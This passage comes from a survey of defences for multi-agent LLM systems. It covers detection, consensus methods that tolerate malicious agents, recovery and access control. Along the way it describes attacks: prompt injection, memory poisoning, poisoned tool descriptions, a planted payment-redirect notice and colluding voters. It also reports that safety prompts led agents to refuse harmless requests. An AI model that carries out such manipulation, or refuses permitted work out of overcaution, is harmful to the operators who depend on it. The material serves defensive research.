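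The system-wide error matters because small changes in several agents can add up. In a trial with six agents, a tool attack changed each agent's state by at most 3.0% but the combined state by 51.8%. Some of that difference may come from how the change is measured, because a percentage change in a combined vector looks large if the agents' vectors partly cancel out.

SAIGuard blocks suspicious messages that come from outside the group. If someone has altered a message between two uncompromised agents, it discards the message and asks the sender to write another, without isolating the sender. If an attack is planted in an agent's own prompt, the tested version replaces the malicious prompt with a benign one.

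The main experiment used eight GPT-4o-mini agents and three attacks per system, and averaged the results over four topologies. Each cell in the table gives the share of tasks on which at least half the agents were right, followed by the share on which the attack succeeded (ASR).

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 84.6 / 19.3% | 87.3 / 9.4% | 87.0 / 9.1% | 88.0 / 8.5% |
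| Tool attack | 40.2 / 54.1% | 66.9 / 18.1% | 68.2 / 17.5% | 88.2 / 9.6% |
| Memory poisoning | 52.7 / 51.2% | 77.8 / 39.7% | 78.4 / 39.0% | 94.3 / 3.4% |
| Messages altered in transit | 77.7 / 14.0% | 86.1 / 2.3% | 87.0 / 0.5% | 89.0 / 0.0% |
| Average | 63.78 / 34.62% | 79.52 / 17.36% | 80.13 / 16.51% | 89.83 / 5.37% |

About four-fifths of SAIGuard's lead over XG-Guard in average ASR comes from memory poisoning. On prompt injection and altered messages, the two differ by less than a percentage point. SAIGuard's higher accuracy under tool and memory attacks fits the argument that isolating agents wastes useful work. But the other defences could only isolate an attacker, while SAIGuard could give it a clean prompt and make it helpful. An operator can restore a standard system prompt from a saved copy, but there may be no clean version of a poisoned document or memory.

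The simulation improved detection modestly. On the memory attacks, 98.4% of the messages that SAIGuard flagged were malicious, and it caught 99.0% of the malicious ones. Without the simulation, these figures fell to 95.2% and 96.7%. The test included many attacks. If three in eight messages were malicious, SAIGuard's false positive rate with the simulation was about 1%. At that rate, about half of the flagged messages would be harmless in a system where only one message in 100 is malicious.

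### Telling agents in advance to resist

Warning every agent beforehand avoids the need to identify the bad one. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents. After normal work had begun, one agent received a malicious instruction meant to make the laboratory robot cause an explosion. The agents could pass the instruction on in their own words, and one of them controlled the robot.

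The researchers compared two ways of preparing the agents. One added general safety instructions to each agent's system prompt. The other gave each agent a "memory vaccine", a false memory of having safely handled a malicious request unrelated to explosions. Each method had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also warns the others or otherwise tries to stop the spread.

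The researchers measured cooperation in a separate test by giving agents unusual but harmless requests. The table averages the results over five OpenAI models, with 36 laboratory runs per model for each defence.

| Preparation | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
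| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety instructions made agents more resistant but much less cooperative. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both kinds of instruction prevented every explosion, but acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with passive instructions and 16.7% with active ones. The vaccines caused no such loss on average, perhaps because an example of a refusal shows an agent which requests to refuse, while a general warning makes it suspicious of anything unusual.

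The effects varied by model. Safety instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe: its share of runs without an explosion fell from 86.1% to 72.2% with passive instructions and 66.7% with active ones. The passive vaccine had no effect on GPT-4o mini, which avoided an explosion in only half its runs, but the active vaccine raised that share to 86.1%.

These results come from older models, one kind of sabotage and 12 attack texts that were not adapted to the defences. The safety measure counts a run as safe if the agents stop talking, so a group that gets nothing done can score well. Accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of how well agents work together, as Peigné and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the study shows that an operator who tested only against attacks could choose the instructions without noticing a large loss of usefulness.

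### Why containment is not recovery

Containment stops an attack from spreading, but recovery is needed to restore what the attack has already changed. Suppose a compromised agent falsely reports that a contractor has passed a security check. A second agent saves a summary of the report in shared memory, a third adds the contractor to a supplier file, and a fourth gives the contractor access to a folder. Cutting off the first agent or rewriting the other agents' messages would leave the summary, the supplier entry and the folder access in place.

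Yang and colleagues list four parts of recovery: finding everything derived from the attack, withdrawing the authority that came with it, repairing the stored information, and checking that the system is secure again. The first is often the hardest, because a summary may share few words with its source. Quarantining the original memory helps only if the system also finds the summaries and files that agents made from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore argues that a rollback can be complete only for copies that someone has found. It recommends stating which copies the operator has repaired and tested, and which remain out of reach.

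Restoring a database may not be enough either. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) points out that reverting the records leaves the corrupted reasoning in an agent's context, the text the model is currently working from. In the contractor example, an agent could read its earlier conclusion in its context and write the false approval back into the restored file.

Backups help if the compromised agent can't reach them. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), protected backups restored the agent's files after all eight attacks tested, but an attack also destroyed backups that the agent could reach. Each successful restore erased the one legitimate update that the researchers had made since the backup. If agents share a memory, restoring it could erase honest work by every other agent.

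Restoring a backup can't undo some effects of an attack. For example, an operator can cancel a contractor's access to documents, but can't make the contractor forget what they have read. For these cases, *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes an approach borrowed from databases in which each step has a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment. None of the 27 works on recovery that the survey examined reported how often recovery succeeds, how much information it loses or what resources it requires.

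## Group decisions that tolerate malicious agents

Removing or repairing agents requires finding out which ones are at fault. Some decision rules instead give an acceptable result even if some agents lie and nobody knows which. Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied such rules for unreliable computers in the early 1980s, describing the problem as one of Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger. An agent is therefore called Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including telling different agents different things.

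### How many malicious agents a group can tolerate

A group reaches Byzantine agreement if all its honest agents settle on the same value, whatever the malicious ones do. In a fully connected network of $N$ agents, $B$ of them malicious, a procedure that guarantees this exists only if

$$N \geq 3B + 1$$

A group of seven agents can tolerate two malicious members, and a group of ten can tolerate three. A group of three can't tolerate any. Suppose agent 1 tells agent 2 to approve a payment, but agent 3 reports that agent 1 told it to reject the payment. Either agent 1 sent conflicting messages or agent 3 is lying, and agent 2 can't tell which. A report from a fourth agent could settle the matter.

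Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, list the assumptions behind this condition: messages arrive on time, receivers know who sent them, and honest agents follow a suitable procedure for at least $B+1$ rounds. If some channels between agents are missing, the group must also satisfy $B < \kappa/2$, where $\kappa$ is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. A star has $\kappa = 1$, because removing its centre splits it, so it can't tolerate even one malicious agent. Neither can chains and trees, where $\kappa$ is also 1, or rings, where $\kappa$ is 2.

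Many of the experiments in earlier sections put three attackers among eight agents, which is above the classical limit of two for a group that size.

Language model agents may not meet these assumptions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* points out that the agents' outputs vary at random and that the number of compromised agents can change as an attack spreads. For example, a group of seven that starts with one malicious agent exceeds its limit of two once that agent has misled two others.

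Classical procedures also count identical values, but two honest agents may word the same conclusion differently. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) tried comparing embeddings of the agents' explanations instead. The differences among honest explanations were larger than the differences between honest and malicious ones. When attackers gave a normal verdict with corrupted reasoning, the embedding filter caught at most 8% of them at a false positive rate of 5%. A stricter output format made the honest answers about twenty times more alike, which suggests that agents should vote on short, structured answers rather than long free-text ones.

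Agreement doesn't ensure a good decision either. Xu, Ounis and colleagues found a flaw in their own protocol. Eight honest agents judging a claim split 5–3 in favour of the verdict "insufficient". Two malicious agents then voted with the minority, and the published tie-break rule turned the 5–5 tie into a win for "support". The protocol certified the result correctly, and two malicious agents in ten is well within the limit, but the honest majority's verdict was still overturned. Requiring a lead of at least one vote fixed the flaw.

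### Seven agents, two of them malicious

Suppose seven agents each rate a supplier's reliability from 0 to 100. The five honest agents give 70, 72, 74, 75 and 79, an average of 74. The table shows how two malicious agents can change the group's score, and what happens if a poisoned document also misleads the honest agents that would have given 70 and 72.

| Situation | Scores in order | Average | Median |
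|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious agents say 0 | 0, 0, 70, 72, 74, 75, 79 | 52.9 | 72 |
| Malicious agents say 100 | 70, 72, 74, 75, 79, 100, 100 | 81.4 | 75 |
| Malicious agents say 0, and two honest agents say 10 | 0, 0, 10, 10, 74, 75, 79 | 35.4 | 10 |

Malicious agents can move the average score a long way, and even further if the scale has no limits. If a trusted program collects one score from each agent and fewer than half the agents are malicious, they can move the median only within the range of the honest agents' scores.

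The stricter limit of one third matters when there is no trusted collector. The malicious agents could then send 0 to some agents and 100 to others, so some honest agents would calculate a median of 72 and others 75. To agree exactly, the agents first need a reliable way to establish what each one reported.

In the last row the attacker still controls only two agents, but four of the seven scores are wrong, so the median is wrong too. The formula applies to agents that give bad values for any reason, so an honest agent with a poisoned source counts towards the number the group can tolerate, just as a malicious one does. If all five honest agents had relied on the same poisoned document, the attacker could have corrupted the median without controlling any agents.

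### When honest agents make the same mistakes

Groups of language models have this weakness even without an attacker, because different models often fail on the same questions. Suppose each of $N$ agents is right with probability $p$, and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of agents that are right as

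$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\left(1 + (N-1)\rho\right)$$

With independent errors, $\rho$ is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as the group grows. With correlated errors it never falls below $p(1-p)\rho$. The number of independent agents that would give the same variance is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the average error correlation was 0.391. Their nine votes were therefore equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391)$, or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

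The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%, and more sophisticated voting methods closed at most 11% of that gap. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these shared errors may reflect ambiguous questions, because the correct answers came from a majority of 100 human annotators and Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree.

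Other tasks show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes three models that were each right about 82% of the time. Their majority vote scored 82.9%, but would have scored 91% if their errors had been independent. The models often failed together because they had retrieved incomplete or misleading evidence, and a poisoned document exploits the same weakness.

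None of these studies included an attacker, so they measure how much protection a vote loses even without an attack. Using models from different companies helps less than one would expect from the number of companies. An operator can at least choose how many votes an action needs. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models on yes-or-no screening tasks. Setting the threshold based on the severity of each kind of mistake reduced the expected loss by about 16% compared with a simple majority. For an irreversible payment, that could mean requiring six approvals out of seven.

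### Separating workers from evaluators

Some Byzantine-tolerant systems for language models appoint a leader, whose answer the other agents vote to accept or reject. A malicious leader can stall the group, and an honest leader's mediocre answer may win enough votes even when better ones exist. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) proposes DecentLLMs, a system without a leader.

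Worker agents answer the user's question separately. Evaluator agents then give every answer between 0 and 20 points on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or departs from the instructions. The evaluators exchange their scores through a broadcast procedure that prevents anyone from reporting different scores to different agents. For each answer, every evaluator then calculates the geometric median of the score vectors $A^1, \ldots, A^n$:

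$$s = \arg\min_z \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lVert z - A^k \rVert$$

DecentLLMs combines the evaluators' score vectors by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, which extends the ordinary median to several criteria at once. It then selects the answer with the highest combined score. It can tolerate malicious evaluators up to just under half the group, rather than a third, because it assumes signed messages and a known limit on delays.

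Jo and Park used up to nine small open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families as workers. The evaluators were stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU academic test, DecentLLMs answered 71 correctly. A system that requires two-thirds of the votes to accept a leader's answer got 64 right, and one that requires a simple majority got 50.

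But Jo and Park did not run those rival systems. They assumed that each would accept an answer of a fixed rank, the fourth or fifth best when there are nine workers. The result shows that the evaluators' top choice was usually better than their middle-ranked ones, but it is weak evidence of how DecentLLMs would compare with a real leader-based system.

DecentLLMs was tested for resistance to attack on one question, with ten workers, one of them malicious, and eight honest evaluators. Malicious evaluators were then added that gave the malicious worker full marks and the other workers zero. DecentLLMs chose an honest worker's answer with up to six malicious evaluators out of 14, but the malicious worker's answer with seven out of 15, as the theory predicts.

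Applied to the published scores, a plain average would have withstood five malicious evaluators and failed at six. The geometric median offered very little advantage here because the malicious answer was so poor. Malicious workers inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random, and honest evaluators gave this answer only about 23 points out of 100 on average. In the same example, an honest worker's wrong answer received a combined score of 83.0, close to the winner's 88.2. A malicious worker that wrote an equally plausible wrong answer would need much less help from corrupt evaluators to win.

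### Letting each agent judge what it receives

Another approach gives more influence to agents that seem more reliable. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CP-WBFT, a method in which agents adopt answers from more confident neighbours. Either the agent states its confidence or a classifier estimates it from the agent's activations. With the classifier, the group's final answer was right on every question even when six of seven agents were "malicious".

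That would far exceed the classical limit, but the malicious agents were mainly weaker models that made mistakes. The test used ten questions per task, chosen because strong models got them right and weak ones didn't. A deceptive agent can also claim to be certain.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, therefore have the receiver do the judging. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1. Each round then has four steps:

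1. The agent sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores every answer it receives by working through the problem itself.
3. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards the lowest, up to a limit of $F$.
4. It reconsiders its answer in light of those that remain.

Suppose $F$ is 2, and an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its six neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.75, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. It discards the answers it scored 0.2 and 0.4 but keeps the one it scored 0.6, even though that score is lower than the one it gave its own answer.

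Most of the tests used four strong honest agents, two weaker honest ones and one malicious agent, with $F$ set to 3. The tests on HMMT, a mathematics competition, used four honest agents and three malicious ones. The table gives the defence success rate (MDSR) for a fully connected network. MDSR here is the share of questions on which a vote of all seven agents was right after six rounds.

| Questions | Strong / weak honest models | CP-WBFT | SAC |
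|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (100 problems) | GPT-4o mini / GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.0% | 80.0% |
| Common sense (30 questions) | GPT-5 / GPT-4o | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 (full set) | Qwen3-4B / Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.2% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking / Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol / none | 10.0% | 93.3% |

In the CP-WBFT results, the malicious agents always reported a confidence of 1.0 and the others followed them, which shows how dangerous it is to trust an agent's own claim of confidence. But this attack targets CP-WBFT's weak point and not SAC's. The malicious agents sent answers that a weak model had written to unrelated questions, and a capable receiver can easily mark these down. A false answer with persuasive reasoning would be a harder test, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of malicious behaviour.

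It is also unclear how much the discussion itself contributes. On HMMT, all four GPT-5.6 Sol agents answered every question correctly before exchanging any messages, so an immediate vote would have scored 100%. After six rounds of SAC, which limited the damage from malicious agents but did not prevent it, their accuracy was 93%. Discussion helps more when agents start with different information or abilities. On MATH-500, for example, the weak agents improved from 42% to 55% and the strong ones from 68% to 72%.

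SAC offers a modest guarantee that every answer an agent keeps will score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This holds if no agent has more than $F$ unreliable neighbours and the network has enough channels. Each agent's own model assigns the scores, so a false answer that the model scores highly can pass the filter. An overconfident agent may also discard correct answers and stay wrong.

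### Whether agents can agree at all

DecentLLMs and SAC were tested on questions with a correct answer, which honest agents can find independently. Two other studies asked agents to agree on an arbitrary number between 0 and 50, so there was no correct answer for honest agents to converge on.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B agents in fully connected groups. Each honest agent started with a random number. In every round, the agents each proposed a number with a reason, then voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if at least two-thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds and the honest agents all held the same number, which one of them had started with.

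Even without malicious agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%, and groups of four did better than groups of 16. Merely warning the Qwen3-14B agents that malicious peers might exist lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Safety instructions similarly made the agents in the simulated laboratory less cooperative.

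The researchers then added between one and four malicious agents to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, and a single malicious agent made agreement collapse. This happened even though one in nine is far below the classical limit and the malicious agents could not send different messages to different recipients. Most failed runs ended in a timeout, and the groups rarely settled on an invalid number. For a payment, a timeout is much safer than a wrong decision, but it still achieves the goal of an attacker who only wants to stop the work.

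Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Such a group should tolerate up to seven malicious agents under the classical condition. In ten trials at the standard randomness setting, the honest agents agreed 70% of the time with no malicious agents, 10% with two and 30% with four. With six, they never agreed in 30 trials, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. These results are consistent with the theory because it only establishes that a suitable procedure exists, and agents may fail to find it by talking.

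The researchers then added a classical filter, ordinary software that removes the $B$ lowest and $B$ highest proposals before an agent reads them. In a fully connected network, this raised agreement to nearly 100%. The filter also worked when the operator overestimated the number of malicious agents. Removing six values from each end gave agreement in every trial with none, two or four malicious agents, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% without the filter. Some of the benefit evidently comes from helping honest agents converge, since agreement rose even with no malicious agents.

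The filter made little difference in a second network that had many channels but was not fully connected. That network met the theoretical condition for up to four malicious agents, and agents without the filter already agreed most of the time. The malicious agents were also easy to filter out, because they pushed towards the ends of the range and did not know about the defence. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker who proposed values within the range of the honest agents' values could evade the filter.

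Both studies used small models, and the gap between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B suggests that stronger models would agree more often. Still, if the agents can submit structured answers, there is little reason to rely on conversation, because a short program can take the median or count the votes and will always finish.

### Choosing the topology

The topology limits how far a bad message travels and determines how many other sources each agent can compare it with. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, tests on groups of six agents from six model families gave an average attack success rate (ASR) of 65% with the attacker at the centre of a star, 33% in a fully connected group, and 24% with the attacker at the edge of a star. An operator who uses a star should therefore protect the central agent most carefully and keep it away from untrusted material where possible.

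No network shape is safest in every case. Higher figures in the table are worse. The rows on harmful tasks come from Hagag and colleagues, whose attacker was the user. The rows on accuracy come from *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which placed one attacker among six GPT-4o-mini agents and measured how far the other agents' accuracy fell over ten rounds.

| Measure | Chain | Star | Fully connected |
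|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful browser tasks completed | 16.0% | 31.0% | 7.0% |
| Harmful tasks completed, second benchmark | 42.5% | 17.5% | 20.6% |
| Harmful tasks completed, OS-Harm | 15.9% | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| Accuracy lost on factual statements | 9.3 points | 28.2 points | 13.7 points |
| Accuracy lost on arithmetic | 2.8 points | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. A chain of agents does well on factual statements when researchers average results over all the agents, because a false claim spreads slowly along it. It does badly when only the final output counts and the faulty agent is in the middle. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured the final output of six systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. One faulty agent reduced performance by 23.7% in linear systems,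 10.5% in flat ones and 5.5% in hierarchical ones, where a higher-level agent compares several versions of the same work.

How information is divided among agents also matters, because extra channels help only if they lead to agents who know something relevant. In *MESA*, the average attack success rate on a customer service task was about 35% in a chain and 10% in a mesh. On a debate task it was at most 7%. The customer service agents each held different facts, so none of them could check a false report, whereas all the debaters could see the question.

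For methods that discard suspicious messages, a more precise design rule comes from the theory of $r$-robust networks. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents within it, at least one group contains an agent with $r$ or more neighbours outside that group. Lee and colleagues require $(F+1)$-robustness for SAC, so that the honest agents don't break up into isolated clusters after each has ignored up to $F$ neighbours. A fully connected group of seven is 4-robust, which allows $F$ to be 3. Sparser networks can also be 4-robust, and SAC's MDSR on the 100 MATH problems was 79% to 80% in all three networks the researchers used.

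In *ResMAS*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to design network topologies that keep working when agents fail. They found that resilience generally rose with the number of agents and channels, and that a hierarchy was more resilient than a centralised layout of the same size. But their faulty agents gave random answers at random times, whereas an attacker would choose the most influential agent and argue consistently.

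*Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes fake agents that act as attackers. In one example, all the agents could read each other's messages at first, but after training the normal agents no longer read messages from the fake ones. This defence works if the fake agents misbehave during training. If a backdoored agent's trigger never appeared in training, the other agents would probably keep reading its messages.

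## Limiting what each agent may read, call and delegate

Access control limits what an agent can do after it reads a message, which even a well-chosen topology doesn't do. It reduces the harm from a malicious message that every detector misses, because an agent without access to payments can't send money. Some attacks will get past the model. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a test of 13 frontier models in which each model obeyed planted instructions in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts.

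Many agents have few limits on what they may read, call or delegate. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has access to all its tools at once, whether or not the task needs them. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) explains that everything in an agent's context can influence its next decision, so an attacker who poisons a web page the agent reads may be able to use the agent's other tools. Tighter limits are hard to set because often the only person available to write them is the user, who may know little about security.

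### One request through three agents

Suppose a company asks its agents to renew a software subscription. A web-reading agent looks up the fee on the supplier's site and reports it to a coordinator, which tells a payment agent to pay. The company has approved one payment of up to $500 to the supplier's usual account. An attacker has planted a notice on the site giving a different account. The web agent repeats the notice in its report, and the coordinator orders a payment of $450 to the new account.

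Yang and colleagues describe attacks that follow this route, in which outside content passes through trusted agents to one with privileged tools. Each step can look valid to the agent that takes it. To see the violation, someone has to trace the whole chain and check where the content came from and who authorised the action. The table shows what each control would do here.

| Control | Where it acts | Effect on this attack |
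|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on who may call whom | Between the web agent and the payment agent | Blocks a direct order, but not one that the coordinator relays |
| Signed identity | When the payment agent receives the order | Blocks an impostor, but the real coordinator sent this order |
| Permissions that only shrink | When the payment service checks the order | Blocks it if the permission names the supplier's account |
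| Labels on untrusted data | When the payment tool receives the account number | Blocks it, because the number came from a web page |
| Restricted return values | When the web agent reports | Blocks it if only the fee may come back |
| Test of what caused the call | When the coordinator issues the order | Should block it if the notice prompted the change of account |

### Signed identities and delegation

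A service that receives a request from an agent needs a way to identify whom the agent represents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes three digital tokens for this purpose. One identifies the user and another the agent. The third, which the user signs, states what the agent may do for the user and when that permission expires or how to revoke it.

When agents delegate to other agents, the service has to check the whole chain. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent signs the permission it passes on. The verifier works back from the last agent to the original permission, checking that every signature is valid, that no permission is broader than the one it came from, and that no link has been revoked. Rules also set which types of agent may delegate to which, and how many hand-offs they may make. A company could, for example, forbid agents that read the web from delegating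 to payment agents.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, that let an agent create a narrower copy of its permission without contacting the original issuer. *AIP* (2026) presents a delegation protocol, built on Biscuits, that rejected all 600 attacks in its tests. But a valid token can't show whether the agent holding it has been misled.

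These designs are also hard to deploy across companies. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no widely used token format carries a delegation chain that a service can verify, and services have no shared vocabulary for permissions. If one service has a permission called "manage invoices" and another has one called "make payments", software can't reliably tell which is broader.

### Permissions that only shrink

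Muruaga describes an agent's permissions as a scope with four parts: the resources $R$ it may use, the types of action $A$ it may take, the classes of data $D$ it may handle, and the combinations of actions $X$ that it may not perform in one session. When one agent delegates to another, software outside both models combines the first agent's scope with the limits of the second agent's role:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{first}} \cap R_{\text{role}}, \qquad X_{\text{new}} = X_{\text{first}} \cup X_{\text{role}}$$

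Action types and data classes combine the same way resources do, so the second agent gets only what both scopes allow, and every ban from either scope still applies. In the example, the payment agent's role might let it pay or refund the supplier, the landlord and the staff. If the coordinator's scope for this task allows only web reading and payments to the supplier, the payment agent can only pay the supplier.

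The bans on combinations deal with a weakness of checking each action separately. An agent that may both read confidential files and send outside email can leak the files without breaking the rule for either action. Hagag and colleagues' tests of browser specialists exposed the same weakness.

Muruaga tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark used to test many of these defences. AgentDojo tests one agent at a time, in the role of an assistant that handles email and files, Slack messages, travel bookings or a bank account. Each test pairs one of 97 user tasks with an attack planted in the data that a tool returns. Software checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of attacks whose goal the agent achieved.

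Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, so that the results would not depend on whether the model itself resisted the attack. In the banking tests, attacks that sent money succeeded 75% of the time without the defence and never with it. The success rate of attacks that altered a scheduled payment fell from 87.5% to 12.5%. Across all four settings, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded despite the defence, and in 14 of them the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user.

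Across 949 pairings of a task with an attack, the strict version of the protection lowered the share of user tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed by 13.9 percentage points. With simulated human approval for high-impact actions, the drop was 8.6 points.

The method also depends on a complete list of banned combinations. On InjecAgent, the benchmark of malicious tool replies, it blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% of them succeeded when Muruaga removed one banned pair from the list. Bans on combinations can't stop an attack that needs only one permitted action, and 60% of InjecAgent's other attacks got through. If the declared task authorised both web reading and payment, the company would need the limit on accounts to stop the subscription attack, because Muruaga's design lets such a task override a ban on that pair.

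There is less evidence on delegation. Muruaga ran 99 scripted chains of two to eight hand-offs, and the software made the expected decision every time. This shows that the rules work as written, but not how often a real group of agents would finish its work under them.

A group of agents can also exceed a user's limit even when each agent stays within its own. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who authorises the purchase of one item. The coordinator asks two agents to buy it, each with permission to buy one, and they buy two. To prevent this, the system has to check and reserve the remaining allowance in a single step, using a shared record.

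Retries create a similar problem, because a request that timed out may still have gone through. Ordinary software repeats the request with the same identifier, so the service can recognise a duplicate. An agent may instead reword the request, split it in two or switch to another tool.

### Tracking untrusted data

Permissions limit an agent's actions but don't record where a particular account number came from. CaMeL, the design with the multi-agent weakness described in the first section, does both by keeping the plan separate from untrusted data. One model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads web pages and other outside content and extracts the values the plan needs. An interpreter runs the program, records the origin of every value and checks a policy before each tool call.

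For the subscription, the plan might be to read the fee from the page and pay it to the account on file. The planted notice can't add a step, because the planning model never reads it. If the second model returned the attacker's account number, the number would be labelled as coming from the web. A policy could accept amounts from a web page but require the account number to come from the company's records.

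If each agent had its own CaMeL, the coordinator's program could still paste the account number into a plain-language order, which the payment agent's planning model would treat as trusted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* prevents this by splitting messages between agents into an instruction part and a data part. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so outside values can be sent only as data, with their labels attached. This protects the receiving agent's plan even if the operator has set no policies.

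CaMeL's main drawback is that it plans before seeing the data. If the supplier's page says that two new products have replaced the subscription, an agent with a fixed plan can't easily adapt. IPIGuard also fixes most of the plan in advance, but it lets the agent use read-only tools freely. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without an attack, IPIGuard completed 73.9% of AgentDojo tasks and CaMeL completed 38.0%. Averaged over four kinds of attack, the attack success rate was 3.4% against IPIGuard and zero against CaMeL.

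### Returning only the fields that were requested

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent plan as it goes but keeps raw outside text out of its context, because a planted instruction gets another chance to work at every later step. In undefended tasks that took four tool calls, an instruction in the first tool result succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% for one in the second and 5.9% for one in the third.

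In AgentSys, the main agent specifies in advance which fields it needs from each tool call, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the tool's reply and returns those fields, and the system then discards the worker's context. A worker may call further tools, but a checking model must first approve any call that changes something, such as sending a message. The checking model receives the user's request and the list of calls, but not the outside text. If it rejects a call, another model removes anything that looks like an instruction from the tool's reply, and the worker tries again.

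Wen and colleagues tested AgentSys on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, where it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 30.7% to 0.8%. The isolated workers alone reduced ASR to 2.2%, but the agent completed only 56% of tasks when not under attack, compared with 64% for the full system. The checks alone reduced ASR to 8.6%.

The main agent accepts any reply in valid JSON, a standard data format, and the list of fields only guides the worker. Even a reply with the right fields can carry an instruction in a text field, such as a name. When Wen and colleagues tested an attacker that refined its text after each failure, ASR rose to 2.1% overall and 6.9% in banking. Stricter rules would help in the subscription example. If software accepted only a number for the fee, the web agent could pass on a wrong amount but not a new account or an instruction.

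### Poisoned tool descriptions

All these methods need the agent to know what its tools do, which it learns from the suppliers' short descriptions. A poisoned description can affect how an agent uses other tools. A backup tool's description, for example, might lead an agent to email out account details before a transfer, even if the agent never uses the backup tool. Many defences still treat the descriptions as safe. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the trusted parts of the system, for instance.

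*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Tool-Guard, a defence against tool descriptions that manipulate how an agent uses other tools. Tool-Guard keeps two lists of tools, with every tool starting on the first. At each step, the planning model chooses an action twice, seeing the descriptions from only one list each time. Before a call runs, one check tests whether it fits the user's request and the steps so far. Another tests whether details such as the recipient appear in the request or in earlier tool results. If a call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves that call's tool to the second list and plans again. The agent can still use the tool, but descriptions on the first list can no longer influence how it does so.

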